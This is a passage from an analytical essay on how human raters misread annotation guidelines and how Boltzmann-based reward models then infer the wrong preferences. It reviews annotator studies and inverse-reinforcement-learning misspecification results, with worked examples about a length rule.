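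Most of the disagreements that Chehbouni and colleagues counted were between neighbouring categories. In 93 cases, one annotator saw a partial answer and the other a failure to answer. In another 66, they differed over whether an answer was full or partial, and in 45 over whether a refusal was harmful. Sharper definitions would probably settle many of these, but they might not have settled a disagreement over a sentence in which a man called Tanaka was too busy to travel because of "his job as a ninja". An annotator with an East Asian background flagged the sentence as harmful, but a North African annotator had not. The first annotator had noticed something that the second hadn't, and a learning system that treated either label as a misreading of the guidelines would not capture this difference.

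Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, prepared their guidelines more carefully. For each of seven tasks, ten professional annotators first labelled about 50 trial items and reported anything that confused them. The researchers answered their questions, revised the guidelines and then had five annotators label each of 1,500 items. Agreement still varied widely. Fleiss' kappa was 0.84 for sorting billing scenarios into 31 classes but 0.39 for a two-option judgement about medical privacy.

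The researchers say their revisions ensured that the remaining disagreement reflects how hard the items are rather than inconsistent readings of the rules. That is probably true of many items, but they didn't report a test of it. Their procedure is good at finding rules that puzzle people, but a rater who has misread a rule often isn't puzzled and so has no reason to ask a question.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

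Experts can also read the same guidelines differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session discussing the scales and practising together, each psychiatrist used a written rubric to score every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

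The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The psychiatrists' reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the quality they were rating. Among the types of risk, responses about suicide produced some of the largest disagreements, and responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) produced the smallest.

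In interviews afterwards, one psychiatrist stressed avoiding harm, another whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from different clinical philosophies rather than from misunderstanding the instructions. The interviews are valuable, and few studies of raters include them. But the printed rubric suggests that misunderstanding may have played a larger part than the researchers think.

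The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a response made the AI's limits clear. One gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2, explaining that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy, and often gave a 4. The researchers treat this as a conflict of values. But the rubric requires a "clear role statement" for a 4, so the stricter psychiatrist seems to have followed the text more closely. A 2 is for a response that has no disclaimer and also oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. The rubric doesn't specify how to score a response that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep. Asking the rubric's writers whether the disclaimer was compulsory might have removed much of the disagreement.

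The researchers themselves seem to have misread another part of the rubric. On the printed scale for severity of harm, 5 means "no foreseeable harm". The strict psychiatrist gave the highest average scores for both severity and likelihood of harm, 4.73 and 4.78, which should mean that this psychiatrist saw the least danger in the responses. The researchers take the scores to mean the most danger and cite them as evidence that the psychiatrist had a coherent, demanding outlook. Unless the psychiatrists used a different version of the scale, this interpretation is backwards, and readers couldn't tell from the scores without checking the rubric.

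### Consistent raters can be consistently wrong

If agreement between raters isn't a safe test, developers could check whether each rater is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people scored material on a 100-point scale. They compared the scores each person gave to identical or very similar items, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. This happened in 20% of the comparisons in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version.

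In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by 13 points on average. The inconsistent raters were therefore not just adding random noise, which helps explain why removing the least consistent ones flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm. The gap could partly reflect how people use the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent. Even so, choosing whose labels to keep can change what the data appear to show.

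Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the raters' inconsistency, because it persisted among raters who had passed attention checks and varied with the wording and content of the prompts. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

The researchers point out that none of these checks would catch a consistent misreading. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. If the developer wanted emotional support but a rater always rewards information, that rater will still give the same answer the same score every time, even when its wording changes slightly, and will pass every test of consistency.

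No number of repeated items will distinguish a rater who understands the length rule from one who has it backwards. At the 20% slip rate assumed earlier, either rater, shown the same pair twice, will make the same choice both times with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Filtering by consistency can even increase the share of raters who misread the rule. In a group of 100 raters, 50 might understand the rule, 25 might have it backwards and 25 might click at random. A consistency check could remove most of the random clickers. If it removed all of them and no one else, the raters who had the rule backwards would go from a quarter of the group to a third.

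Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods for this problem, including interviewing raters about what they think the criteria mean. They also recommend a method from educational and psychological testing: looking for items that otherwise similar people from different groups answer differently, which can suggest that the groups understand the item differently.

High agreement can also hide a mistake in the guidelines. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* retells a story about researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and, after much work, got their coders to agree. But *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights. The coders had apparently applied the rules as written, but the rules didn't describe what most viewers would call violence.

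### Why raters misread

Poor instructions are an obvious cause. *DialCrowd 2.0* (Huynh, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 56 language tasks available on Mechanical Turk during one week in August 2021. The instructions for 28% of the tasks were incomplete, ambiguous or unrelated to the task. Most of those were incomplete, and a worker can't follow a rule that the author left out. The survey didn't test whether workers had understood the instructions.

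When instructions are ambiguous, people may fall back on their experience of similar tasks, according to research that Huynh and colleagues cite. The psychiatrists may have similarly relied on their clinical training, which had already given each of them an idea of what a good response looks like.

Ordinary language can have the same effect. In the dog experiment, people did worst when the researchers wanted something that the words didn't naturally suggest. This is a problem for AI developers, whose guidelines give technical meanings to everyday words such as "helpful", "harmful" and "correct". Adding detail doesn't always help. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* warns against defining vague concepts exhaustively, because rigid rules can interfere with the understanding that people bring to the task.

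Low pay may contribute by giving workers a reason to hurry. Of the 54 tasks for which Huynh and colleagues had pay data, 44% paid less than $7.25 an hour. But they note that studies disagree about whether higher pay improves quality, and they offer no evidence about how pay affects misreading.

A rater's understanding can also change during a job. Pradhan and colleagues mention earlier findings that annotators interpret guidelines differently as they get used to the task. A misreading might therefore disappear after a few hundred labels, or appear halfway through the job. A method that assigns each rater a single fixed interpretation can't represent these changes.

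Some labels that look like misreadings may instead reflect the rater's motives. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to split some money and the other can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. People who believed that their choices would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even though it cost them money. They understood the game, but they seem to have wanted the AI to learn about fairness. Raters who know that their labels will train a chatbot could likewise choose the answer they think would teach it a good lesson, even if another answer fits the guidelines better.

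### The missing numbers

Almost all of this evidence comes from online marketplaces, public datasets and small groups of specialists. Leading laboratories now buy much of their data from professional vendors, whose raters work with long guidelines and more supervision. Those raters may misread guidelines much less often. They could also misread some points more often, since longer guidelines contain more rules to get wrong.

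Outsiders can learn little from published data about how often raters misread guidelines. Jafari and colleagues cite a review that found most major papers on RLHF don't report how often raters agreed. The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs on which raters disagreed most, so Zhang and colleagues had to get them from its creators. A company could estimate misreading directly by asking a sample of raters to explain each rule in their own words, or by giving them gold items on which the likely misreadings lead to different answers. Some companies may already do this internally.

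The example in which a quarter of raters have the length rule backwards therefore can't be checked against real figures. That share doesn't seem unreasonable for a new task with thin instructions, given that when Pradhan and colleagues asked 15 people to look for ambiguous dogs, six failed to produce a plausible example. It's probably much too high for a closely supervised team like that in OpenAI's second summarisation project, whose raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

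## What does a standard noise model conclude from a misreading?

Nobody knows how many raters misread a typical guideline, but we can work out what a learner would infer at different rates. The result depends on how the learner explains labels that don't fit the rest. Most reward models rely on the Boltzmann model, which treats every such label as a slip. If a minority of raters have the length rule backwards, a learner that uses this model will still infer that shorter answers are better, but by less than the guideline writers intended. If a majority have it backwards, the learner will infer that longer answers are better.

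### The Boltzmann model

Suppose a person chooses one option from a set, and *r*(*c*) is the reward of option *c*, meaning how good it really is. The Boltzmann model gives the probability of each choice as

P(*c*) = exp(β *r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β *r*(*c′*)), where the sum runs over all the options *c′* in the set.

When the options are two answers, A and B, this simplifies to

P(A) = σ( β (*r*(A) − *r*(B)) ).

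The same function σ appears in the standard loss for training a reward model. With β = 1, that loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Boltzmann model gives to the rater's choice. Anyone who trains a reward model in the usual way is therefore using the Boltzmann model, even if they have never thought about how raters make mistakes.

The rationality parameter β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the better option. A negative β means they tend to choose the worse option, and Jeon and colleagues call the extreme case "anti-rational". Researchers often leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Setting β to 1 is less arbitrary than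 it sounds, because we can infer only β multiplied by the difference in reward from people's choices. If people pick the shorter answer 80% of the time, its reward could be higher by 1.39 with β = 1 or by 0.69 with β = 2.

In this model, errors also become rarer as the better answer's advantage grows. With β = 1, a person picks the better answer 73% of the time if its advantage is 1, and 95% if its advantage is 3. That is reasonable for slips, since people are less likely to click on the wrong answer when the right one is obvious. But it is the reverse of what a misreading produces, because a careful rater who thinks the rule favours longer answers will make errors most reliably on the pairs where the difference in length is easiest to see.

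Jeon and colleagues justify the formula with an argument from information theory. They start from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose all we know about someone is that their choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Many sets of probabilities fit this description. Under the principle of maximum entropy, we choose the most spread-out one, because any other would assume information we don't have. We maximise the entropy, −Σ P(*c*) ln P(*c*), while keeping the average reward at its maximum minus ε and requiring the probabilities to sum to 1. Setting the derivatives to zero gives ln P(*c*) = β *r*(*c*) + a constant, which is the Boltzmann formula. We choose β to make the average shortfall equal to ε, so a larger shortfall means a lower β.

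This is a good argument if the average shortfall is all we know. If we also know that some raters may have misread a particular rule, the same principle requires us to use that information too. The argument also adds very little when there are only two options, because a single number, the probability of choosing A, describes the choice completely. Some value of β will fit any probability strictly between 0 and 1, provided the two rewards differ.

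The stronger assumptions come in when a learner combines many labels. It usually applies the same β to every rater and every pair. It also multiplies the probabilities of the individual choices, as Jeon and colleagues do when they combine several pieces of feedback. They note that this requires the choices to be independent once the reward is fixed. Slips may satisfy that condition, but repeated errors by someone who has misread the guidelines don't.

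### What happens when we pool the labels

In the running example, each rater picks the answer they didn't intend 20% of the time. If they all understand the length rule, 80% of the labels on pairs of correct answers will favour the shorter one. Training moves the reward model's predicted probability towards that share, so with β = 1 the shorter answer's inferred advantage is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

Now suppose a fraction *m* of the raters have the rule backwards, and everyone labels the same number of pairs. The share of labels favouring the shorter answer becomes 0.8(1 − *m*) + 0.2*m*, or 0.8 − 0.6*m*.

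| Raters who have the rule backwards | Labels favouring the shorter answer | Shorter answer's inferred advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 44% | −0.24 |

When 30% of raters misread the rule, the learner gets the direction right but underestimates how much length matters. This can change the system's behaviour, because the reward model has to weigh length against other qualities. Suppose the guidelines also favour a clear layout, everyone understands this, and the better-organised of two equally long answers wins 75% of the time. A clear layout is then worth ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. If the two qualities simply add, a short, cluttered answer should narrowly beat a long, clear one, because the actual advantage of being short is 1.39. But the learner estimates that advantage at only 0.49, so it ranks the long, clear answer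 higher.

When 60% of raters misread the rule, the estimated advantage of the shorter answer changes sign, and more data increase the learner's confidence in the wrong answer. If 100 labels split 44 to 56, the usual 95% confidence interval for that advantage runs from about −0.64 to 0.15, which includes zero, so the data don't settle which length is better. With 1,000 labels in the same proportion, the interval runs from −0.37 to −0.12, and with 10,000 it runs from −0.28 to −0.20.

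More careful raters wouldn't fix this either. If nobody slipped and 60% misread the rule, only 40% of labels would favour the shorter answer, and its inferred advantage would fall from −0.24 to −0.41. If 30% misread the rule, eliminating slips would raise the advantage from 0.49 to 0.85. It couldn't rise further, however important the authors thought the rule was, because 30% of labels would still favour the longer answer.

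Misreading and carelessness can also produce the same pooled labels. If all the raters understood the rule but carelessly slipped on 38% of pairs, 62% of labels would favour the shorter answer, exactly as when 30% of raters misread it. The learner would infer an advantage of 0.49 in both cases. Checking which rater gave each label would show a clear difference between the two groups, but the standard method doesn't use that information.

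### Errors that repeat

In their short position paper *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object that most methods treat human feedback as noisy but unbiased. They argue that models of people should be personal, contextual and dynamic. People bring different knowledge and personalities to a task. Their behavior also depends on the setting, so a doctor may check an AI system's advice more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. People also change as they learn or get tired.

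This fits misreading, which can depend on a rater's previous jobs and fade with practice. However, Lindner and El-Assady list research questions but report no experiments, so they don't measure how much harm the simpler model does. They also acknowledge that researchers like it because learning from people is much harder without assuming that their feedback is unbiased.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, make a more precise objection. They imagine someone who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the person has taken route A four days in a row. If we know what the person wants, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, with the same confidence as on the first. It treats the previous choices as four independent errors that carry no information about the next choice.

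The same thing happens with raters. Suppose the learner assumes that shorter answers are better and that raters pick them 80% of the time. One rater then picks the longer answer ten times in a row. The probability of ten such slips is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, yet the learner still predicts with 80% confidence that this rater will pick the shorter answer in the eleventh pair. If the assumption about length isn't fixed, the learner will lower its estimate of how good short answers are, which changes its predictions for all raters equally. It can't conclude in either case that this rater has an unusual idea of the rule.

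Laidlaw and Dragan propose modeling a person as choosing a policy, a complete plan for what to do in each situation, instead of making each choice afresh. They give each policy a probability proportional to exp(β × the total reward it would earn on average). The learner starts with these probabilities and updates them as it watches the person. Someone who has taken route A four times probably has a policy of taking route A, so the learner predicts route A for the next day.

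The test used recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens tested, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted players' next actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate recordings of other players, although it had seen no human data beforehand and had to adapt to each player during a game of less than three minutes.

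This is strong evidence that people's errors repeat, at least in Overcooked, and that a learner can exploit the repetition, but it's weaker evidence that the same model would help with guidelines. The researchers knew that the players wanted to deliver soup. A learner that trains on raters' labels has to infer the reward, and ten choices of the longer answer might mean that longer answers are better. Choices alone can't, in general, settle both what someone wants and how they go wrong. The new model also assumes that people are usually close to optimal. It gives a reasonable probability to habits that do little harm, such as taking a slightly longer route, but a very low one to a policy that gets an important rule backwards, so a learner would need a lot of evidence from the same rater to infer such a policy.

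### What a wrong model costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the damage by simulating people with known biases. They used simulations because researchers can't check an inference about a real person's goals unless they already know those goals. They created eight kinds of irrational behaviour by altering the Bellman equation, a standard formula for working out how good an action is given what is likely to follow. Some simulated people looked only a few steps ahead, some were too optimistic, and some thought they could control random events.

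The researchers then compared a learner that knew the person's bias with one that assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the biases did. Sometimes the Boltzmann learner ended up with worse beliefs than it started with, so it would have done better to ignore the person. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see far enough ahead to notice a bigger one. The Boltzmann learner takes this as evidence that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

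The length rule can produce the same result. Before training, a learner might favor neither short nor long answers. If 60% of the raters who label its training data misread the rule as its opposite, it learns to favor longer answers, which is worse than having no preference.

Biases sometimes helped the learner when it had the right model of them. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned well ahead behaved much the same whatever their goals were, so the learner found out almost nothing about those goals. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved more differently depending on their goals, and the learner gained about half of the information it needed. But when a rater reads a length rule backwards, even a learner that knows this gets no more information from that rater than from one who understands the rule.

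Chan and colleagues also found that a learner that knew the type of bias but had the wrong estimate of its strength still did much better than the Boltzmann learner in many cases. This suggests that a learner might benefit from allowing for a backwards length rule even if it had only a rough idea of how many raters had made the mistake. But nobody in these simulations was following written instructions, and the learner had to know what kind of bias to look for.

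#### Adjusting β

A simpler remedy would be to keep the Boltzmann model and choose β more carefully. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β was much more harmful than underestimating it. When someone makes a mistake, the probability the model gives their choice under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. A learner with a high β therefore treats mistakes as strong evidence about what the person wants.

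Suppose the learner considers only two possibilities, that the shorter answer is better by 1 or that the longer answer is better by 1. Each label then multiplies the odds by e^β in favour of whichever length the rater chose. In 100 labels from a group with 60% misreading, raters choose the longer answer 12 more times than the shorter one. A β of 1.39 is right for individuals who slip 20% of the time, but it leads the learner to odds of about 17 million to one in favour of longer answers. With a β of 0.25, the odds are about 20 to one. The learner is wrong in both cases, and the same number of good labels would bring it back to even odds. Until then, the learner with the lower β is far less confident and has more reason to be cautious.

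When β is uncertain, Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing too low rather than too high. They think it is better still to estimate β by asking people to give feedback according to a reward the researchers already know. In simulations, a fitted β gave better results than the default for people who were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not for people who were too optimistic. The researchers also tried the method on seven volunteers, who navigated a grid with deliberately slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting β helped the learner interpret the volunteers' navigation, which was full of mistakes, but made little difference to the comparisons, which the volunteers got nearly all right.

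This method has two problems when raters misread guidelines. First, it works only if people understand the reward the researchers asked them to pursue, so someone who misreads the calibration instructions will look unreliable when they are really doing a different task. Second, β is a single number. If we fitted it to gold items about length in a group where 60% had misread the guidelines, it would be negative, and the learner would reverse the labels. That would correct the preference about length, but if the learner used the same β everywhere, it would also start to prefer false answers to true ones, even though the misreaders had judged those answers correctly.

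#### Do better models of people give better rewards?

If no model of human behaviour is exactly right, we would like small errors in the model to cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that small errors in the model can cause large ones in the reward. They considered problems in which people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions and any model of the person, they could construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour was as close to the model as they liked, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward was more than half the largest possible.

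Their construction is rather contrived. The imaginary person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except that the probability of their actions spikes at the points that happen to appear in the data. The researchers think this is unlikely to occur in practice.

They also proved a more encouraging result. Suppose that the logarithm of each action's probability always curves downwards as the parameters of the reward change, by at least some amount *c*. (This is strong log-concavity.) Then

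expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × the error in the model of the person,

where the error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Halving the error in the model would halve this upper limit.

To test this on people, the researchers recorded ten volunteers playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from how the volunteers flew. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed they were experts inferred the wrong location. The learner's estimate steadily improved as the researchers moved its model closer to the volunteers' behaviour.

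Hong and colleagues take this as a reason for optimism, and it's the best evidence here that improving models of real people is worthwhile. But they combined all ten players into a single imitation of human flying and used it in place of people in the test. That is a sensible way to study a mistake most players share, though it tells us less about a group in which some people follow one rule and some follow its opposite. The mathematical guarantee may not cover such a group either, because a mixture of log-concave probabilities isn't always log-concave. Even where the guarantee applies, its limit on the reward's error is loose when the model of the person is badly wrong, as it is when 60% of raters misread the rule.

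*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) argues that better predictions don't always lead to better inferences. It compares two assumptions about someone demonstrating a task. A literal person does the task well, while a pedagogic one chooses actions that will teach the learner something. For example, a learner that doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass might see someone take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person might take either route, but a pedagogic one would walk on the grass to show this. A learner that expects to be taught will therefore conclude with some confidence that the grass is off limits, even though the person may not have thought about it.

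Milli and Dragan proved that if a person and a learner have the same goal, it is safer for the learner to assume the person is literal than to assume the person is teaching. By definition, a literal learner responds as well as possible to a literal person, so a learner that expects teaching can't do better with that person. A teacher adapts to the literal learner, so the two of them do at least as well as the literal learner would with a literal person. Mistaking a teacher for a literal person is therefore never worse than the opposite mistake.

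Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through a grid where tiles of some colours lost them points. Some participants were only trying to score, while the others knew that someone else would learn from their route. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal learner did slightly better than the one built to assume teaching, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. They suspect that people vary in how much they teach, which makes that second learner less accurate. Giving it a separate estimate of how much each person was teaching didn't improve its performance.

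This result is a useful warning against replacing the Boltzmann model with something more elaborate, especially since some raters probably do choose labels to teach the system. But it doesn't show that taking labels literally is safe when raters have misread the guidelines. The proof requires the literal learner to have an accurate model of a literal person, and a learner that assumes everyone has understood the rule is wrong about a rater who has it backwards.

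### How much error can the Boltzmann model tolerate?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) provides the strongest theoretical defence of the Boltzmann model. It examines how far people can depart from a learner's assumptions before the learner draws the wrong conclusion, even with unlimited data. Under its more lenient test, the inferred reward only has to lead to the same best behaviour as the true one.

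The Boltzmann model passes this test under weak conditions. Whatever the true reward is, people must choose the best option more often than any other, and they must choose every option at least occasionally. If several options are tied for best, people must choose those equally often and more than the rest. The probabilities don't otherwise have to follow the Boltzmann formula. Skalse and Abate proved that no departure from the older assumption, that people always choose optimally, is safe. This is a good reason to prefer the Boltzmann model if a developer has to pick one of these two simple models.

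They also applied a stricter test, which requires the inferred reward to rank all possible ways of behaving in the right order. The only error the Boltzmann model can contain and still pass is a wrong value of β, which scales all differences in reward by the same factor and so leaves their order unchanged.

The paper doesn't discuss misreadings, and its theorems concern sequences of decisions, but we can treat a comparison between two answers as a one-step sequence. If the answers differ only in length and 30% of raters have the rule backwards, the shorter answer still gets 62% of the labels. It is still the most common choice, so the learner passes the lenient test. If 60% of raters have the rule backwards, the shorter answer gets 44% and the learner fails.

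A smaller minority of misreaders can change the majority label when the answers also differ in another quality. Suppose raters choose between a short, cluttered answer and a long, clear one. For raters who understand the length rule, the short answer is better by 1.39 − 1.10 = 0.29, so they pick it 57% of the time. Raters who have the rule backwards think the long answer is better on both counts, and they pick the short one only 8% of the time. If 30% of raters have the rule backwards, the short answer gets 42% of the labels. It loses its majority once more than about one rater in seven misreads the rule.

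The learner fails the stricter test at any of these rates, because a misreading isn't equivalent to a wrong β. When 30% of raters misread the length rule, the inferred value of being short falls by about two thirds, while the inferred value of a clear layout stays the same. No single change to β would lower one value and leave the other unchanged.

Skalse and Abate reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They replaced the pass-or-fail tests with a measure of how differently two rewards rank behaviour. They proved that, for the Boltzmann model and any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, even a tiny departure from the predicted behaviour can produce a large error in the ranking.

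The length rule shows how this can happen near a tie. If the share of raters who have it backwards rises from 49% to 51%, the share of labels favouring the shorter answer falls from 50.6% to 49.4%, and the learner switches from preferring shorter answers to preferring longer ones. This is also why Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring errors by the numerical distance between rewards. On that measure the switch looks trivial, because the shorter answer's inferred advantage moves only from about 0.02 to −0.02.

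The later paper also shows that a learner's mistake about how much a person discounts the future, or about what the person's actions will cause, can badly distort the inferred reward, however small the mistake. The discounting result doesn't apply when choices have no effect on what happens next, so it has little bearing on raters who judge one unrelated pair after another. It could matter more for a learner that watches people carry out long tasks. As in the earlier paper, a wrong β is harmless by this measure.

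These worst-case results rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that large errors are common, and the Lunar Lander experiment suggests that a learner can often do reasonably well with an imperfect model. For a misread guideline, the practical risk depends mostly on how many raters share the misreading and how close the competing answers are. A developer who sees only the pooled labels doesn't know how many raters share it. If 62% of labels favour the shorter answer, a third of raters could have the rule backwards, or everyone could understand it but few apply it with much care.

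## Can confusion be told apart from intention?

A developer who knows which rater gave each label can usually distinguish a careless group from one split over the length rule. But these records don't show which side understood the rule. To decide that, the learner needs either an assumption about people or evidence besides the labels.

### Any goal can explain any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into two parts. The reward *R* is what the person wants, and the planner *p* turns *R* into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and misunderstandings. Behaviour is *p*(*R*), the planner applied to the reward. An observer sees the behaviour and tries to infer both parts, which is a little like trying to work out two numbers knowing only that they multiply to 12.

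Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour when given that reward. Their one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour. A rater who always picks the longer answer could therefore want anything. More data wouldn't help, because the result holds even if the observer already knows what the rater would do in every situation.

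Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change which option is best, and watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can resolve many of the other ambiguities, though it may resolve nothing if the person is irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result, which implies that whatever the observer decides to do, some possible reward makes that decision at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

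Scientists face a similar problem, since infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, and they usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). By this measure, some absurd explanations are very simple, such as that the rater wants nothing and gives these labels by rote, wants only to give exactly these labels, or wants to avoid giving them and fails every time. Each adds only a line or two of code to a description of the behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter, because every explanation has to reproduce that behaviour.

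They then argue that a sensible explanation would be longer, since it has to specify details such as how strongly each bias affects each decision. They offer this only as a conjecture, and it's the weakest part of the paper. A sensible explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce human behaviour, which is complicated too. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because they are built from the behaviour.

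Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that treats every reward as *p* would treat its opposite, so −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Applying −*p* to −*R* gives *p*(*R*), which is the original behaviour. A chess player who usually wins may want to win and be good at it, or may want to lose and be terrible at losing. These explanations are almost equally simple because they differ only by a pair of minus signs, but an assistant that wrongly believed the second would help the player lose.

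### Two stories about the length rule

To apply this to guidelines, let *R* be the authors' wish for shorter answers and −*R* a wish for longer ones. The planner now covers everything between the authors' intention and the rater's click. A rater who understands the rule is *p*, and one who has it backwards is −*p*. With the 20% slip rate from before, there are four possibilities:

| The authors wanted | The rater | Chance of picking the longer answer |
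|---|---|---|
| Shorter answers | Understood | 20% |
| Shorter answers | Misread | 80% |
| Longer answers | Understood | 80% |
| Longer answers | Misread | 20% |

Suppose a rater picks the longer answer in eight of ten pairs. That record is 4⁶, or about 4,000, times likelier in the 80% rows than in the 20% rows, so the learner can soon disregard the 20% rows. Two explanations remain. Either the authors wanted short answers and the rater misread the guidelines, or the authors wanted long answers and the rater understood. Each further label is equally likely under both explanations, so even a million labels would leave the odds between them unchanged.

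A real misreader doesn't perfectly match the reversed planner −*p*, because they still prefer true answers to false ones. But the learner still can't tell whether the rater misread the rule about length, since it can reverse the planner for that rule alone. A preference for simplicity might even make things worse, because describing a rater who follows every rule but one takes slightly longer than describing a rater who follows them all. The simpler explanation is therefore that the guidelines' writers wanted long answers.

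Adding more raters doesn't remove the ambiguity either. If 30% of them favour longer answers, the guideline writers may have wanted short answers and been misread by 30%, or wanted long answers and been misread by 70%. Most developers would reject the second explanation, and they would usually be right, but they would be assuming that guidelines rarely confuse most readers. That assumption didn't always hold in the dog experiment by Pradhan and colleagues.

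This problem is easy to miss even in a mathematical treatment of biased feedback. In the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) tries to calculate how many questions a learner must ask to recover from bias. He imagines two worlds in which the right answers to certain hard questions are opposite. Raters favour the right answer to those questions with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. In the September 2025 version, he concludes that a learner who knows which questions are hard can tell which world it is in by asking enough of them.

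But both the right answer and the bias change between the two worlds, so the changes cancel out. Suppose ε is 0.1 and each question has two possible answers, A and B. In one world, A is right and raters pick it 60% of the time. In the other, B is right but raters pick it only 40% of the time, so they still pick A 60% of the time. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner can't work out which one it is in, however many questions it asks. Gaikwad's test counts how often the raters are correct, which the learner can't observe without already knowing the answers, so his upper limit on the number of questions fails. His lower bound on the learner's loss is true but far too optimistic, since it shrinks towards zero as the learner asks more questions and the real loss doesn't. The calculation would work if raters favoured the right answer in both worlds, but then the learner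 would have to know in advance that they weren't confused.

### Evidence from outside the labels

Suppose the learner starts by assigning equal probability to the guideline authors wanting short answers and wanting long ones, and that any given rater has a 10% chance of having the rule backwards. One rater then consistently picks longer answers. The odds that this rater misread a rule favouring short answers, rather than understood one favouring long answers, are 1 to 9. Based on the labels alone, the learner should assign a 90% probability to the authors having wanted long answers, but a developer also has other evidence.

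Now the learner reads the guidelines, which say "prefer the shorter". Suppose that authors who want short answers write this 95% of the time, and that authors who want long answers write it 5% of the time, because they drafted badly or forgot to update an old document. The learner has to decide whether the rater or the author made the mistake. The odds that the rater misread the guidelines are now 0.1 × 0.95 to 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.095 to 0.045, which is a probability of 68%.

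A comprehension question could provide more evidence, but only if the two explanations predict different answers to it. "Which answer should you pick when both are correct?" would be useless, because the rater will say "the longer one" in either case. It would be better to ask what the guidelines say about length and compare the reply with the text. A misreader will probably say that the guidelines ask for fuller answers. A rater who knows that the authors really want long answers, perhaps because a trainer said so, is more likely to remember that the text says the opposite. If 90% of misreaders and only 10% of these informed raters fail the question, a failure multiplies the odds of misreading by nine.

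| Evidence | Odds of misreading | Probability of misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.1 to 0.9 | 10% |
| Labels and guideline text | 0.095 to 0.045 | 68% |
| Labels, text and a failed question | 0.855 to 0.045 | 95% |

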